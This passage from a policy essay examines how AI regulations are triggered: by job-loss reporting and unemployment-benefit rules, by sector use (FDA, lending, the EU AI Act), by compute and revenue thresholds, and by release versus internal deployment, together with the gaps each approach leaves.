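Policies on jobs and services need different triggers from rules on frontier models, and Congress has sometimes treated the two separately. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the act, a draft from June, put its frontier model rules and its workforce measures in separate titles.

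One proposal is to make employers report jobs they cut because of AI. Since 2025, New York has asked employers, on the form they file before large layoffs, whether automation is a reason. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed that large employers report AI-related layoffs, new hires, retraining and unfilled vacancies to the Labor Department every quarter. Counting unfilled vacancies would help, because AI seems so far to have slowed hiring more than it has caused layoffs. But the employer decides what caused a cut, and may prefer to blame "restructuring" or to attribute to AI a cut it would have made anyway.

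Support for people who lose work need not depend on why they lost it. Many American states use an optional rule that extends unemployment benefits when the state's unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. Legislators designed the comparison with earlier years to detect recessions.

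Job losses from AI could easily fail to trigger this rule. If AI pushed unemployment up by a quarter of a point a year, from 6.0 to 6.5 percent over two years, the rate would meet the first condition but would be only about 8 percent higher than two years before, so the state would pay nothing extra. The losses might also be concentrated in a few occupations. If 6 percent of a state's workers were in exposed jobs and a third of them became unemployed, the overall rate would rise by two points, and a state that started at 4 percent would still miss the threshold. A rule for AI would need separate figures for each occupation and should drop the comparison with recent years.

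A capability trigger would start support for displaced workers too early. Chatbots could draft reports and write code in late 2022, but two years later they had made no significant difference to pay or hours in the Danish records that Humlum and Vestergaard studied. A government that had begun paying compensation when the ability appeared would have spent two years compensating people whose pay and hours had not measurably changed, with no way to tell which of them would eventually lose their jobs. Early retraining could also be wasted if AI affected the new occupation before the old one. But a government can use capability milestones to prepare, for example by passing the rule and building the payment system before jobs are lost.

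Sector rules are also triggered by use. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews software that a company wants to market for a medical purpose, so a chatbot doesn't need its approval just because it reads X-rays well. This is sensible because test scores can't show how a tool will perform with real patients and busy doctors, as Epic's sepsis tool demonstrated. In finance, American lenders that turn someone down must give specific reasons, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and attaches duties to it, although negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

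Another advantage of rules about use is that they apply no matter who built the model. A hospital in Ohio has the same duties whether its software runs on Claude or on a Chinese model its staff downloaded for free.

### Models the rules miss

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. If methods keep improving 8.4-fold a year, developers will be able to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth as many after about 13 months (ln 10 / ln 8.4 ≈ 1.08 years). Models as capable as those California now covers would then need only about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the EU's threshold, and a few months later they would fall below that too. Meanwhile, companies keep buying more chips, so more models with no unusual capabilities will pass both thresholds.

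The EU is better placed to deal with this because the Commission can change the threshold and designate a small but capable model. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the evidence every year, according to a California Legislature analysis, but it can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Neither system updates its threshold automatically, so both depend on officials noticing in time that a change is needed.

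The revenue test leaves a different gap. Revenue measures adoption, and a developer that keeps its best model secret may have few customers. A laboratory funded by investors could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and use it for its own research, and California would not require it to produce a safety framework or a summary of internal risks. Such a company might gain a strategic lead without the public noticing. The July FRONTIER Act also counted AI spending, which fits this risk better, but its middle tier still required $50 million in revenue.

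Foreign open-weight models are harder to regulate. The EU's rules apply to any developer that places a model on the European market, even if it is based elsewhere and gives the weights away. The Commission can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. American approval rules would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China, and a licence that delayed American models would have given American defenders less time with a better one. Governments can regulate the companies that host such models and the hospitals or banks that use them. None of these rules constrain criminals who run the models on their own machines, so the remaining protection is to fix vulnerable systems before the weights are released.

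### The case for starting at release

Most rules still start at release despite these gaps, and doing so has practical advantages. A regulator can see a release, but has to take a company's word for when training reached a certain stage or when internal use became "extensive", a term that SB 53 doesn't define. Dates that both sides can see make it easier to prove a violation. A regulator can also keep a product off the market, which gives a company that wants customers a reason to cooperate.

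Rules triggered by release also avoid interfering with research. If officials had to approve every checkpoint, a company might train fewer experimental models, including ones meant for safety research, and universities would struggle with the paperwork. Putting evaluators inside companies would mean more people could leak or steal the weights. Government control over research also gives officials more chances to abuse their power, and the dispute over GPT-5.6 makes that risk less hypothetical.

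These are good arguments for using a release trigger to address misuse by customers. They are much weaker for theft, accidents during development and a secret lead in AI research, which can all happen before release. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and asked the Senate to require that models be examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

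Release rules can also lengthen the period when a model is used only inside the company. If approval takes 60 days, the company's staff have 60 more days of exclusive access, and can use the model to build the next one. Rivals and the public have to wait, and so do defenders unless the regulator gives them early access.
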